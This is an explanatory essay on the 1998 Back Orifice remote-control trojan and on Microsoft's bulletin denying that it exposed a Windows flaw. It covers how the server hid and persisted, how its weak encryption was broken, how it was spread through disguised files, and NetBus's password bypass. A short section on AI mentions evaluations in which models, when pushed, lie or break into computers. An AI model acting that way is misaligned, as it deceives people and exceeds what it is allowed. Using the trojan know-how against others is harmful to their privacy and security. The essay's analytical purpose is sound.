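# Back Orifice and Microsoft's claim that remote-control trojans were not a Windows flaw

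## Windows, the Cult of the Dead Cow and the dispute of 1998

Back Orifice is a program that lets someone control another person's Windows computer over a network, usually without that person knowing. The American hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) released it for free in August 1998 for Windows 95 and Windows 98. The name is a pun on BackOffice, Microsoft's package of server software. The group meant the program to show how little protection Windows gave its users. Microsoft replied the next day with a security bulletin, *Information on the "Back Orifice" Program* (1998), denying that the program exposed any security problem in Windows, on the grounds that a user had to install it before it could do harm.

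Microsoft and cDc agreed that Back Orifice broke nothing in Windows and used functions that Microsoft had built in and documented. They disagreed about whether an operating system is flawed if any program can quietly take over the machine, or whether the blame lies with whoever wrote the program and whoever ran it. People still argue about Microsoft's answer because the facts of the case don't settle that question, which depends on what one thinks the maker of a product owes its users.

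### Programs, privileges and accounts

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and through which all other programs work. A word processor, for example, saves a letter by calling a Windows function. The operating system is therefore the natural place to limit what programs may do. A program's privileges, meaning what it may do on the computer, are usually those of the person who started it. If Anna may delete a file, so may any program she starts, whether or not it shows her what it is doing.

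How much this matters depends on what Anna is allowed to do. On Windows NT, the system Microsoft recommended for business, an administrator could create any number of user accounts, group them, and permit or restrict their access to any resource on the computer, according to Microsoft's *Chapter 6*, on NT security. On disks that used NTFS, NT's own way of organising files, the administrator could also set permissions on single files and folders. These applied both at the machine and over the network, according to TechsHelps' *Controlling Access to Files and Folders*, a copy of Microsoft documentation. So an office could give a clerk an account that could write letters but not alter system files, and a program the clerk ran by mistake would have the same limits.

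Windows 95 and 98 were consumer systems and had no limited accounts. A person could type a name and password at start-up, but this only selected that person's settings and stored passwords. It did not restrict what their programs could do to the machine. Both systems kept their files on disks in an older format, FAT, which has no permissions for individual files. Windows 95 did offer protection for folders that a user shared with other computers, and TechsHelps' *Protecting Files*, another copy of Microsoft documentation, describes how one permission covered the shared folder and everything in it. That permission limited access from other computers on the network, but not from a program already running on the computer, which could open the files directly. Microsoft presented the design as a balance suited to home users and pointed customers who needed more security to Windows NT Server.

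In its reply to the bulletin, Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) accepted Microsoft's statement that Back Orifice, once installed, had only the rights and privileges of the user. That could have restricted the program on Windows NT, but on Windows 95 the user's rights covered the whole machine.

### Clients, servers, addresses and firewalls

Back Orifice has two parts, a client and a server. A server is a program that waits for requests and answers them, and a client is a program that sends the requests, as a web browser does when it contacts a website. The Back Orifice server runs on the victim's computer, and the client runs on the controller's. In FRONTLINE's *reid and count zero*, Reid, a member of the Cult of the Dead Cow, explained that a person using the client could see a distant computer's screen, take over its mouse and keyboard, and copy files in either direction.

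The Back Orifice client has to find the server before it can send it commands. Every computer on the internet has an IP address, a number that identifies it to other machines. A second number, the port, determines which program on the computer receives the traffic. In 1998, many home users went online by telephone through an internet provider that assigned a new IP address for each connection.

Microsoft cited changing internet addresses and firewalls as reasons not to worry, and Cult of the Dead Cow disputed both. A firewall is a device or program that sits between a computer or office network and the outside and lets through only the traffic its rules allow. Companies often had one, but people who dialled in from home generally did not. The group argued that providers with hundreds of thousands of dial-up customers could not reasonably put them all behind a firewall, because that would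 cut them off from most of the internet.

### Trojans, vulnerabilities and misuse

A trojan horse, or trojan, is a program that a person runs believing it to be something else. In Microsoft (1999), Jason Garms, a Microsoft product manager, gave the example of an e-mail that invites the recipient to double-click on a greeting card but whose attachment does "bad things". A virus, by contrast, copies itself, which Back Orifice did not do.

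cDc disliked the word trojan. Answering questions from readers of the technology news site Slashdot, Omega (1998), in *cDc Responds to Questions About Back Orifice*, preferred "remote administration tool", which means software that lets a person operate a computer from another computer, with or without its user's knowledge. Trojans, he argued, generally have a fixed and destructive goal, and nothing about Back Orifice was inherently destructive. Internet Security Systems, a security company whose alert Packet Storm (1999) reposted, allowed that the program could serve as a simple monitoring tool but judged that its main purpose was to keep control of another machine. The two labels don't exclude each other. A remote administration tool becomes the contents of a trojan as soon as somebody hides it inside a game. Still, in its press release, Cult of the Dead Cow's *Running a Microsoft Operating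 System on a Network?*, the group advertised that the server could be attached to any other Windows program and would not appear in the list of running tasks. A technician helping a colleague has little need of either.

The dispute depended on the distinction between a vulnerability and a misuse. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone do what the product was supposed to prevent. If a picture viewer runs hidden commands when someone opens a doctored photograph, the viewer has a vulnerability, because opening a photograph should never start a program. But if someone sends out a program that deletes files, labels it as a game, and a recipient runs it, Windows has done what it was supposed to do, which is to run the programs that people start. In its bulletin, Microsoft made the misuse argument, which is that the harm came from how people used the product and not from a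 fault in it.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "supposed to prevent". Microsoft had never promised that Windows 95 would stop one program from hiding itself or from reading stored passwords, so on a narrow reading the system had no vulnerability there. In cDc's view, a system sold to people who were about to go online should have offered that protection, whatever its maker had promised. The catalogues of the time did not settle the question. UC Davis' *Back Orifice*, the university security laboratory's entry on the program, gives a candidate number from the CVE list, a public register of known security problems. The register included that number even though its description, "a hacker utility or Trojan Horse is installed on a system", refers to the condition of one infected computer, not a fault in Windows.

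### Who the two sides were

The journalist Joseph Menn, who wrote a book about cDc, described its early history in CyberWire's *Cult of the Dead Cow author Joseph Menn extended interview*. Boys of about eleven to thirteen started the group in Lubbock, Texas, in 1984 or 1986 (its own press releases give 1984). The local bulletin boards, message systems that people reached by modem, had thrown them out for being too young and ignorant, so they started their own. They took their name from an abandoned slaughterhouse in the town and published numbered text files of essays, fiction, jokes and some writing on hacking. The group had perhaps fifty members in total, with about twenty active at any one time.

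Kevin Wheeler, known as Grandmaster Rat, founded the Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) and ran its stage shows in a cowboy hat and chaps. A member called Sir Dystic wrote Back Orifice. Luke Benfey, known as the Deth Vegetable, was the group's Minister of Propaganda and handled the press, and Omega edited the text files. Several members also belonged to the L0pht, a Boston hacker collective that published security advisories and testified before Congress in 1998. In Decipher's *Q&A*, Menn described the two groups as "the classic good cop, bad cop". He said that if a vendor ignored the L0pht's advisories, cDc would get its attention by other means.

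In the Cult of the Dead Cow's press release, Sir Dystic named two legitimate uses for Back Orifice, remote technical support and employee monitoring, but the release also mocked Microsoft's security at length. Microsoft fairly complained that it couldn't tell whether the program was meant as an administrative tool or as proof of a weakness.

Reid was plainer when he looked back in the FRONTLINE interview. He said Microsoft's systems ran on 90 percent of desktop computers, and that the company was urging their owners to go online with a product he considered completely insecure. The group wanted Microsoft to admit this, and hoped that users would then stop keeping credit card numbers on their hard drives. More optimistically, it hoped for a strong security model in Windows. By his account, neither happened. He acknowledged that Microsoft's task was harder because each new version of Windows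 had to stay compatible with older, insecure ones.

Menn gave CyberWire a similar account. He said that ordinary criminals could already break into Windows machines and Microsoft was doing nothing, so the group set out to embarrass the company in the media. He acknowledged to Decipher that more people would certainly get hacked as a result. The Cult of the Dead Cow was less direct about this harm. In its *Morality Alert*, published three days after the release, the group asked whether releasing the program had been immoral, then spent most of its answer attacking Microsoft's dealings with China. It hardly mentioned the people whose computers strangers would now be controlling.

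Publicity of this kind was common among hackers of the period. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* traces how hackers in the 1990s won acceptance as security professionals, partly by publishing vulnerabilities openly and partly through stunts and work with the media. Such publicity is also a reason to treat the group's accounts of itself with some care. Menn told Decipher that he insisted on seeing internal e-mails because he couldn't take the members' word for anything. He concluded that another of their stories, about an alliance with underground dissidents in China, was largely or wholly invented.

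Only one private exchange between the two sides is known in any detail. On 4 August, Scott Culp, security product manager for Windows NT Server, wrote to the Cult of the Dead Cow asking to discuss the vulnerabilities that the group believed its program exploited. The group reproduced his e-mail and added that a member had called him back immediately and told him that the biggest vulnerability was "Windows 95/98 itself", and that Culp had agreed. This account of the call comes only from the group.

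Microsoft's public position was different. Before the release, Paul Leach of Microsoft wrote on a security mailing list that if he installed a trojan on his own system he would be "toast", and added, "What a revelation." Omega quoted the remark. The following summer, Microsoft's own press service asked Garms, the lead product manager for Windows NT security, whether a flaw in Windows let outsiders control PCs. He answered, "Absolutely not." Culp and Garms both worked on NT, the only current Windows system that the 1998 program did not run on.

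### The sequence of events

- **21 July 1998.** cDc announces Back Orifice in a press release from San Francisco. Microsoft later gave this as the date of release, which the group corrected.
- **29 July.** Omega answers the questions from Slashdot, where some had suspected a hoax.
- **1 August.** The group demonstrates the program at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The session is listed in InfoconDB's *Introducing Back Orfice for NT*, a title that is wrong about the system as well as the spelling.
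- **3 August.** The download opens. Cult of the Dead Cow counted at least 35,000 downloads by the end of 7 August, a figure that nobody outside the group appears to have checked.
- **4 August.** Microsoft publishes its bulletin, which it revises on 7 and 12 August. The group answers it point by point.
- **10 July 1999.** The group releases Back Orifice 2000 (BO2K), a successor that also runs on Windows NT.

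A Tech Monitor correspondent writing about the conference downloaded the program for research and accidentally installed the server on a company PC. After "a couple of frantic emails" and the removal of the program, the correspondent could confirm most of cDc's claims about what it did. The episode supports Microsoft's point that nothing happened until a person ran the program, but it also shows that a technology journalist who knew what the program was could run it by mistake.

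### The same argument about AI

Developers and commentators now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, produces text in response to text. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, browse websites or send messages over many steps with little supervision. In an evaluation, researchers put a model or an agent into a chosen situation and record what it does. Some evaluations tell the model to reach a goal at any cost, threaten to replace it, or try to trick it into breaking its rules, and what it then does is called elicited behaviour. When a model lies or breaks into a computer in such a test, a common reply is that the result counts for little because somebody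 had to push the model into it. Microsoft's reply had the same form, with the user who installs the program in place of the researcher who writes the prompt. The argument is easy to make in both fields because a trojan needs someone to run it and a model seldom does anything without an instruction.

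## How Back Orifice worked and how it got onto computers

Microsoft's reply depended on a person having run the program, so it matters what the program did when run and how people came to run it. The fullest description of the program is the manual for its first public version, Cult of the Dead Cow's *Back Orifice Remote Administration System* (1998). Security companies analyzed the program within days of its release. Their findings agree with the manual on most points but contradict the group on the strength of the encryption.

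### Installing the server

The download contained eight files, but only the server, `boserve.exe`, had to reach the victim. At about 120 kilobytes, it was small enough to go unnoticed inside a larger program. Two other files were clients, one graphical and one for typed commands, and another let the attacker change the server's settings before sending it out.

When someone ran `boserve.exe`, it did four things:

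1. It copied itself into `c:\windows\system`, the folder where Windows keeps its own components.
2. It added an entry to the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings, under the heading RunServices. Windows starts the programs under that heading whenever the computer starts.
3. It deleted the file that the person had just run.
4. It opened a UDP port and waited for instructions.

X-Force, the research team at Internet Security Systems, confirmed the copy, the registry entry and the open port in its advisory of 6 August, *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998). Unlike TCP, the other common way of sending data over the internet, UDP sends each packet by itself without first opening a connection.

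By default, the server used port 31337, which spells "eleet" (elite) in hackers' digits-for-letters slang. It required no password and saved a copy of itself as " .exe", with a space before the dot, which looks like a program with no name in a list of files. An attacker could change all three settings and also choose the description in the registry and a plug-in to start with the server.

cDc presented the self-deletion as a convenience for administrators, who could copy the server into a computer's Startup folder and leave it to install itself and clear up. The same feature suited anyone who wanted to leave no trace. Upgrades needed no visit either. The person at the client uploaded a newer server and started it, and the new copy shut down the old one, took its place and deleted the uploaded file. Omega told Slashdot's readers that several copies could run on one computer at once, each on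 its own port, so a victim who found and removed one might still have another.

The client could also find servers whose addresses its user did not know. If the user entered an address with an asterisk for the last number, such as 1.2.3.*, the client tried every address in that range. Any Back Orifice server there replied with the computer's name and the server's version number. Microsoft listed knowing the victim's address as one of three conditions for a successful attack, and this search largely removed that condition.

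### What the client could do

The group listed just over fifty commands in the manual.

| Area | What a person at the client could do |
|---|---|
| Files | List, read, copy, delete, search for and compress files; share a folder over the network; send and fetch files, including through a web browser |
| Registry | Read, add, change and delete settings |
| Programs | See what was running, stop it, or start something else, visibly or hidden |
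| Keyboard and screen | Record what the victim typed; save a picture of the screen |
| Camera and sound | Take stills or video from an attached camera; play a sound file |
| Passwords | Show the screen-saver password and the passwords Windows had stored for the current user |
| Network | See the computer's connections, make or break them, and pass traffic on to another address |
| The machine itself | Show a message box, freeze the computer or restart it |
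| Plug-ins | Load, list and stop extra modules that other people had written |

Several commands left no sign on the victim's screen. Windows normally marks a shared folder with a picture of a hand, but folders shared through Back Orifice had no such mark. The keystroke log recorded the name of the window along with the text, so someone reading the log could tell a password from a line of a letter.

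Back Orifice could relay traffic through the victim's computer, so an attacker could use that computer against other people, with the traffic coming from the victim's address instead of the attacker's. Plug-in authors could add whatever commands they liked and run them inside the server's hidden process.

Cult of the Dead Cow claimed some features for Back Orifice that have no command in the 1998 manual. Its press release advertised a built-in packet sniffer, a tool that records passing network traffic and can pick out passwords. A sniffer was later available as a separate plug-in. Reid told FRONTLINE that someone using the client could take over the distant computer's mouse, but he may have been thinking of the 1999 successor.

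Cult of the Dead Cow also gave two accounts of how much control the program offered. On its download page, *Back Orifice Windows Remote Administration Tool*, the group promised more control of the machine than the person at the keyboard had. In its reply to Microsoft, it said the program could do only what the user could do with suitable software installed. The second account is nearer the truth, because the server ran with the user's privileges. The attacker's advantages were that they had better tools and that the user did not know anyone was using them.

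The first version had flaws. It did not log keystrokes typed into MS-DOS windows, and the passwords it recovered could end in stray characters. If someone opened a command window remotely and disconnected without closing it, leftover Windows processes could stop the computer from shutting down. The computer would then stay on the "Please wait..." screen forever, according to the group, and the victim would have had little reason to suspect an intruder.

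### Why it needed no bug

Back Orifice did only things that legitimate software also needs to do. A backup program reads every file on the disk, an installer writes to the registry and sets a program to start with the computer, and a help-desk tool copies the screen. Windows 95 and 98 let any program the user started do all of this, so cDc did not need to break in. The group said Back Orifice used only calls, or requests to Windows, that Microsoft had documented.

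Back Orifice could recover stored passwords. Windows offered to remember the passwords for a user's dial-up account, network drives and websites. To reuse a password, Windows had to be able to recover it, and Back Orifice requested the recovered passwords from Windows. David Bovee, a security engineer at the internet provider Verio Northwest, independently tested part of this. In ESJ's *Remote Administrative Command GUI Wreaks Havoc on Windows* (1998), he reported that he had set his screen saver with "a pretty good password" and that Back Orifice "trivially decrypted it". He had not yet seen it recover the stored network passwords, though he understood that it could.

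cDc told Microsoft that Windows kept frequently used passwords in clear text. ESJ described encrypted files instead, with names ending in .PWL, and on that point the group seems to have overstated its case. The difference meant little to a victim if a program running on the machine could have the passwords decrypted anyway.

Bovee called the threat to Windows NT networks "the real problem with Back Orifice". Office workers logged on to these networks from Windows 95 machines, and the passwords stored on those machines included the ones for NT. Back Orifice did not run on NT, but an attacker who collected a clerk's NT password from a Windows 95 machine could log on as the clerk and then try known methods of gaining administrator privileges.

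The group's second example was sharing folders without the user's knowledge and listing the passwords on folders already shared. The third was that Back Orifice stayed off the list of running programs that appeared when a user pressed Ctrl-Alt-Delete. According to the group, a more thorough tool could find and stop the server, but Windows 95 came without one, and Windows 98 included one that users had to install separately.

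Back Orifice fits X-Force's definition of a backdoor: a program that hides on a computer and lets whoever installed it return later without the normal authorisation and without exploiting a vulnerability. The antivirus company Sophos, in its entry *Back Orifice*, noted that many commercial products offered the same sort of control. It considered Back Orifice "undesirable" because of its odd default file name, its deletion of the original file and its ability to attach itself to another program. On this account, Back Orifice differed from ordinary office software mainly in how well it hid.

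### The encryption

cDc advertised that the program encrypted its traffic "so only the intended client can control the server". X-Force showed three days after the release that this was false.

The program turned the attacker's password into a hash, a number computed from a text so that the same text always gives the same number. It then used the hash as the key. The hash was two bytes long, which is sixteen binary digits, and sixteen binary digits can take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different values. However long a password the attacker chose, the key was one of those 65,536 numbers. (The UC Davis entry, which draws on the X-Force advisory, gives 65,535 keys and also misprints the port as 31377.)

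*Tracking the Back Orifice Trojan On a University Network* (Knudsen, 2002) reproduces a worked analysis by SingCERT, Singapore's computer emergency team, of how the program used the key. The key was the starting value for a formula that produces a long series of numbers, always the same series for the same key. The program combined each byte of the message with the next number in the series using XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

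When the attacker had set no password, the key was 31,337. The formula multiplies this by 214,013, adds 2,531,011 and takes eight binary digits from the middle of the result, which gives 228. Every request began with an asterisk, whose number in the standard character code is 42. The first byte that travelled over the network was therefore:

```
228    1110 0100
 42    0010 1010
----------------
206    1100 1110
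```

The server had the same key, so it also generated 228. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original value, so combining 206 with 228 gave back 42, the code for an asterisk.

Every request began with the eight characters `*!*QWTY?`, which the server used to recognise its client. These characters also made the encryption easy to break, because an eavesdropper who captured one request could try each of the 65,536 keys until the decrypted packet began with them. A wrong key would almost never produce them, because eight bytes can take 2⁶⁴ values, or about 18 billion billion.

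That gave X-Force the key, but it still needed a password to type into the client. The team hashed random passwords until one produced the same key. Any password that did so would work, even if it wasn't the one the attacker had chosen. If the hash spreads passwords evenly, finding a match takes about 65,000 guesses on average. The team reported that the whole process took a few seconds at most on a Pentium-133, a modest home computer by 1998. It then used the password to make a server display a warning to the administrator and shut itself down.

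SingCERT's analysts captured a request of only 21 bytes that asked the other computer for a list of everything at the top level of its main disk. It contained the eight opening characters, the length, a packet number, a code for the command and the text `c:\*`.

Back Orifice exposed an infected computer to more people than the attacker who had put it there. Anyone with the free client could take over if the attacker had kept the default settings, and if the attacker had set a password, anyone able to watch the traffic could work out a substitute password. An administrator at the infected computer could more easily open the server file in a text editor and read its settings, including the password, in the last few lines.

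This also weakened the group's case that Back Orifice was a tool for administrators. Sophos pointed out that a company using it on purpose would let eavesdroppers on its network read the sessions and then connect to the machines. Sophos assumed that no well-informed administrator would want that.

Defenders also used this weakness. The developers of Snort, a free program that watches networks for attacks, had it compute signatures for all of the roughly 65,000 keys in advance and compare traffic against them. This method detects Back Orifice on any port. Cisco's *Back Orifice Detection Preprocessor*, part of the documentation for its security products, describes a detector that looks for the same eight characters.

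### How it reached a computer

Back Orifice did not copy itself from one computer to another, so someone had to put the server on each machine and start it, or get the owner to do so.

Attackers usually hid Back Orifice in something the computer's owner wanted. Indiana University's help page *What is Back Orifice?* warned that the program usually came attached to other files or programs and could be disguised as part of almost any software installation. ISS X-Force's *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998), published a month after Back Orifice's release, described two free add-ons for hiding it that cDc offered on its website. Silk Rope joined the server to almost any existing program, and Saran Wrap hid it inside a standard type of software installer. When the victim ran the combined file, the server installed itself and then the original program ran as usual. A game, for example, would still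 work, so the victim had no reason to be suspicious.

In *Internet Wide DOS Attack using IRC*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Bencsath (1998) wrote that people often passed Back Orifice around as a game over the instant-messaging service ICQ and the chat network IRC. He feared that someone would do worse by slipping it into genuine software on a magazine's cover disc.

Two more plug-ins on the group's site saved the attacker from searching for victims. Speakeasy made the infected computer log on to a chat server and announce its address. Butt Trumpet sent the address by e-mail.

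An attacker could also use a flaw in other software. Omega took his example from a paper by DilDog, another member of cDc, about a buffer overflow in NetMeeting, Microsoft's program for internet calls and conferences. In a buffer overflow, a program fails to check the length of incoming data, and the excess spills past the memory set aside for it into neighbouring memory, where carefully chosen data can take control of the program. In DilDog's scenario, the victim receives an e-mail with a sexual invitation and a NetMeeting contact file, and opening the file lets the attacker install Back Orifice or anything else.

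This is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but the flaw was in NetMeeting, and Back Orifice was only the program installed through it. Omega was describing what an attacker could do, and X-Force mentioned no infection of this kind in either of its advisories.

Installing Back Orifice was simpler with physical access, because anyone at the computer could run the server or leave it in the Startup folder. A stranger could sometimes reach that folder remotely, because some home users had unknowingly shared their disks with the whole internet. Knudsen quoted a security company's warning that a trojan placed there this way would run the next time the owner logged in. The owner did not have to download or open anything, and the mistake, if it was one, was the sharing setting.

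The last method exploited the program's fame. By early September 1998, a file called BoSniffer was circulating widely as a cure for Back Orifice. Ken Williams of the Packet Storm security site examined it and found a Back Orifice server with the Speakeasy plug-in. Yau (1998), in *Another BO detector that is actually a trojan*, forwarded Williams's analysis to Bugtraq. When people ran BoSniffer to protect themselves, it connected their computers to a chat channel called #BO_OWNED and announced their addresses there every few minutes. Bencsath described another supposed remover that only moved the server to a different port.

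### NetBus

In its September update, X-Force also covered NetBus, which had most of Back Orifice's functions and a few more. The person in control could open and close the victim's CD-ROM drive, listen through the microphone and exchange typed messages with the victim. Unlike Back Orifice, NetBus also ran on Windows NT. X-Force wrote that NetBus had already been available but had only recently come into wide use as a hacking tool.

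NetBus protected its users even less than Back Orifice did. It sent commands without encryption and stored its password in the registry as plain text. A client logged in by sending a line with a 0 in the middle, followed by the password. X-Force found that a client could log in with any password by sending a 1 instead of the 0. NetBus was also easier to detect, because it always used the same TCP ports and sent its name and version to anyone who connected.

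Microsoft could truthfully say that Back Orifice did not run on NT, but because of NetBus, NT customers could not conclude that remote-control trojans affected only Windows 95 and 98. NetBus also came before Back Orifice, so cDc had not created the danger. cDc did publicize it, and X-Force thought that intruders broke into more computers after Back Orifice was released.

### How far it spread

No reliable count of victims exists. The largest figures are Cult of the Dead Cow's own download counts. The group reported at least 35,000 downloads by the end of 7 August 1998 and, in its July 1999 press release for the next version, 300,000 from its main site and mirrors. If both figures are right, people downloaded about 7,000 copies a day in the first five days and fewer than 1,000 a day on average afterwards, which looks like a rush of curiosity followed by steady interest.

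The number of downloads sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of victims. Security researchers, journalists and antivirus companies all needed copies, and some people must have downloaded Back Orifice more than once. Frank Knobbe, a consultant interviewed by ESJ, expected much of the trouble to come from curious employees trying the program on the office network. The count could also be too low, because one person with one copy could infect any number of computers, and the victims of a doctored game were not counted.

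By 10 September, X-Force had received over fifty e-mails from people asking for help with computers that Back Orifice or NetBus had compromised, and it had seen many infected machines appear in the chat channel #bo_owned. Fifty is a small number, although most home users would not have known to write to a security company. The team did not count the two programs separately, and its employer sold a product that detected Back Orifice, which gave it some reason to stress the threat. The chat channel is also limited evidence because only machines running the Speakeasy plug-in appeared there. BoSniffer used the same channel, so an unknown share of those machines belonged to people who had been trying to get rid of Back Orifice.

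A better source is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected incident reports from across the internet and had no product to sell. FedCIRC (1998), the computer incident service for American federal agencies, forwarded CERT's summary in December. CERT received only "occasional reports" of computers with Back Orifice or NetBus installed. Most reports came from sites that had noticed strangers scanning their networks for copies already installed, and these arrived daily. However, CERT heard mainly from organisations that monitored their networks, and the people most at risk were home users on dial-up connections, so its reports may have understated the number of infections.

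Bencsath explained that anyone could use the client to open a message box on an infected computer and tell its owner about the infection. Most owners, he said, took the message for a joke or thought the warning was the attack.

An infection could come to light by accident, as happened at the large American university where Knudsen worked on computer security. In February 2001 an Australian internet company complained to the university that its computers were sending "tens of thousands of messages" to an address that did not exist. Three people spent eight days on the problem and traced it to student computers, at first nine, that were running Back Orifice with the Butt Trumpet plug-in. The messages bore the name "Butt Trumpet 2000", so the server was probably the 1999 version.

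The plug-in should have sent one e-mail from each computer and then stopped. But the mail company had suspended the attacker's account, so every message failed. The university's firewall log shows individual computers trying again about every ten minutes. At that rate, nine computers would make about 1,300 attempts a day and take more than two weeks to reach 20,000. Unless many more machines were involved, the infection was probably weeks old before anyone asked about it. None of the students had complained of anything strange. Knudsen suspected a file disguised as a film or a song on the student network, but he never found it, and the Australian company had not kept its records long enough to show who had collected the mail.

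## Microsoft's bulletin, claim by claim

The students whose computers sent all that mail to Australia had probably run a file they thought was a film or a song. By the reasoning in Microsoft's security bulletin MS98-010 of 4 August 1998, they had installed the program themselves, so Windows was not at fault. Microsoft revised the bulletin twice, and only the last version, 1.2 of 12 August, stayed on its website. Much of the first version is also known because the Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) copied it into its rebuttal.

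### The argument

Microsoft did not number its steps, but in version 1.2 Microsoft (1998) argued roughly as follows:

1. Back Orifice can do nothing to a computer until somebody installs it there.
2. "As with all other software, a user must make the choice to install it."
3. Anyone who installs software from an unknown or untrusted source takes a risk.
4. If the computer is weaker afterwards, the program introduced the weakness.
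5. Back Orifice therefore "does not expose or exploit any security issue" in Windows.

The fifth step follows from the first four only if we assume that an operating system has no security problem when the harm comes from a program its user installed. Microsoft neither stated nor defended this assumption, which was exactly what cDc denied.

"Expose" and "exploit" are also different claims. To exploit a flaw is to use it to do what the system should prevent. Microsoft was right that Back Orifice did not do this, and its opponents agreed. cDc insisted that the program took advantage of no bugs, and Omega quoted with approval a Slashdot reader who wrote, "The program itself isn't an exploit." To expose a problem is only to make it visible, and cDc claimed to have done that by showing that any program on Windows 95 could collect the user's passwords and hide from the user. Microsoft's case about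 installation is irrelevant to whether Back Orifice exposed a problem.

The fourth step is half true. Back Orifice did add a weakness of its own, because its poor encryption let strangers take over from the original attacker. But even before anyone installed Back Orifice, Windows let any program retrieve the stored passwords.

A week earlier, Microsoft's Paul Leach had made the argument as a joke, writing that installing the trojan would leave him "toast" and ending with "Major security hole." He meant that the danger was too obvious to count as a discovery. The joke relies on everyone already knowing that one bad program can ruin a Windows 95 machine, which was the fact cDc wanted people to be upset about. Omega responded by asking whether installing a Microsoft application would also leave him toast, and pointed to DilDog's paper on the flaw in NetMeeting. That was a fair criticism of Microsoft's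 software, but it changed the subject from what a trojan can do to how an attacker gets in.

Microsoft added that remote-control programs could be misused and that people should get them from reputable vendors. This is sound advice for people who want one, but most victims of Back Orifice did not want one and did not know they were getting one.

### Whether a deceived user has chosen

Microsoft listed three conditions for a successful attack. The first was that the user must "deliberately install, or be tricked into installing" the program. This covers both an administrator who wants Back Orifice and a teenager who double-clicks a game that contains it. Earlier in the bulletin, Microsoft described both as making "the choice to install it".

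The teenager chose to run a game. Suppose a householder opens the door to a man dressed as a meter reader, who then steals the silver. Nobody would blame the locksmith, because the lock did not fail and the householder chose to open the door. But nobody would say the householder chose to be robbed. The word "choice" suggests both that nothing happened until a person acted and that the person accepted what followed. Microsoft's condition supports only the first claim.

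A better version of Microsoft's argument is that users who were tricked into installing Back Orifice were careless, because they chose to run a file from a stranger when they knew or should have known that this was dangerous. Microsoft said something close to this when it told customers to avoid untrusted sources and "unsigned" programs. A digital signature is a code attached to a file that shows who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. If someone had hidden Back Orifice in a signed game, the signature would no longer have matched, and a user who checked could have noticed.

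The Cult of the Dead Cow objected that this advice left people with only the software of large companies. The group recalled a time when anyone with a good idea could write a program and share it with friends. It asked for a version of Windows that could monitor and block a program's access to the disk and the registry. People could then run software from anywhere without giving it free access to the computer, even if its author meant harm or a virus had infected it.

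The charge of carelessness also fits some victims badly, since the people who ran BoSniffer, the fake cure that was really Back Orifice, were trying to be careful. Microsoft knew that attackers could use its name in the same way. Its bulletin MS98-008, about flaws in its e-mail programs, warned customers that Microsoft never sent patches by e-mail and that they should not install any attachment claiming to be one (Microsoft, 1998).

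### Installation

Microsoft called its conditions "a very specific chain of events", but cDc disputed every one of them. Microsoft's phrase is reassuring because a whole chain is less likely than any single event in it, provided that the events are separate obstacles.

On installation, the group replied that bugs and common misconfigurations often let an attacker run a program on a Windows machine without the user's approval or knowledge. Microsoft's own bulletins support this. MS98-008 described how attachments with extremely long file names could crash Outlook 98 and Outlook Express, and how a skilled attacker could run code placed in the file name. Outlook Express failed only when the user tried to open the attachment, but Outlook 98 could fail while downloading the message, before the user had opened anything.

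Microsoft published patches for this flaw on 27 July, then discovered a variant and published new patches on 11 August. So when the company told customers on 4 August that an attack would work only if a user installed the program or fell for a trick, even those who had applied the July patches still had vulnerable e-mail software. Microsoft repeated the claim on 12 August.

Taken literally, the condition was false and cDc was right, but the group's point mattered less in practice. Nobody is known to have spread Back Orifice through the Outlook flaw, and cDc conceded that attackers did not need it. The group wrote that even without such a flaw, it was easy to give average users a reason to install programs from untrusted sources, and "It happens all the time." Microsoft's condition already covered that case with the words "be tricked into installing". Both sides therefore agreed that deception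 was a common way to get the program onto a computer, though Microsoft said so to calm its customers and cDc to alarm them.

Microsoft could have corrected its wording as Indiana University did in its help page, which said that Back Orifice must be run "by itself or by another application". That condition is accurate, but it applies to all software and leaves out the user's choice, on which Microsoft's argument depended.

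Another bulletin from the same month shows that Microsoft did not generally treat a user's part in an attack as a reason to deny a flaw. In MS98-011, e-mailed to subscribers on 18 August, Microsoft (1998) described a fault in Internet Explorer 4 that let a web page run code on a visitor's computer. The victim had to visit a website built for the purpose, and an attacker would presumably have had to lure people there. Microsoft still called the fault a vulnerability and patched it, although it had no reports of affected customers. The two cases differ because double-clicking on a program ought to start it, while looking at a web page ought not to start a stranger's program. Microsoft would have had a stronger case on Back Orifice if it had made this distinction instead of appealing to the user's choice.

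### The address

Microsoft's next condition was that the attacker must know the user's IP address. cDc called this untrue and pointed to the client's search function. Microsoft was correct in the narrowest sense, since the client needs an address to send a command to, but the condition did little to hinder an attacker.

On 4 August Microsoft had gone further, writing that computers were generally not vulnerable if their internet provider assigned a new address for each connection, as "the vast majority" of providers did. The group answered that the vast majority of providers drew the new address from the same subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses. If a victim had the address 1.2.3.17 on Monday and 1.2.3.90 on Tuesday, a search of 1.2.3.* would find the computer on both days. Neither side gave figures for its claim about providers.

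Such a search took little time. The last number in an address can take 256 values, and a request to each, at about 50 bytes including the addressing information, adds up to roughly 13,000 bytes. A 33.6-kilobit modem, common at the time, could send that in about three seconds. Even if a large provider spread its customers over 65,536 addresses, the modem could cover them all in about 13 minutes. A real search would have taken longer, since these times allow only for the speed of the line, but an attacker could leave it running overnight.

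Plug-ins described in ISS X-Force's September update also let an attacker skip the search by making an infected machine announce its own address. The update came out a month after the bulletin, so Microsoft could not have considered the plug-ins if the group had not yet published them. But the search was in the program's first version, so Microsoft had no such excuse for overlooking it.

### The direct connection

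Microsoft was more accurate about its last condition, that the attacker must be able to connect directly to the user's computer. On 4 August it wrote that there must be no firewall between the two. cDc answered "Incorrect" but agreed with most of the point, saying it could recommend nothing better for Windows machines than "a good, properly configured firewall". Its objection concerned firewalls with gaps. Back Orifice could use any port, so if a firewall let any UDP traffic through, an attacker could choose an open port. The server could also send files out over TCP, and firewalls generally restrict outgoing connections less than incoming ones.

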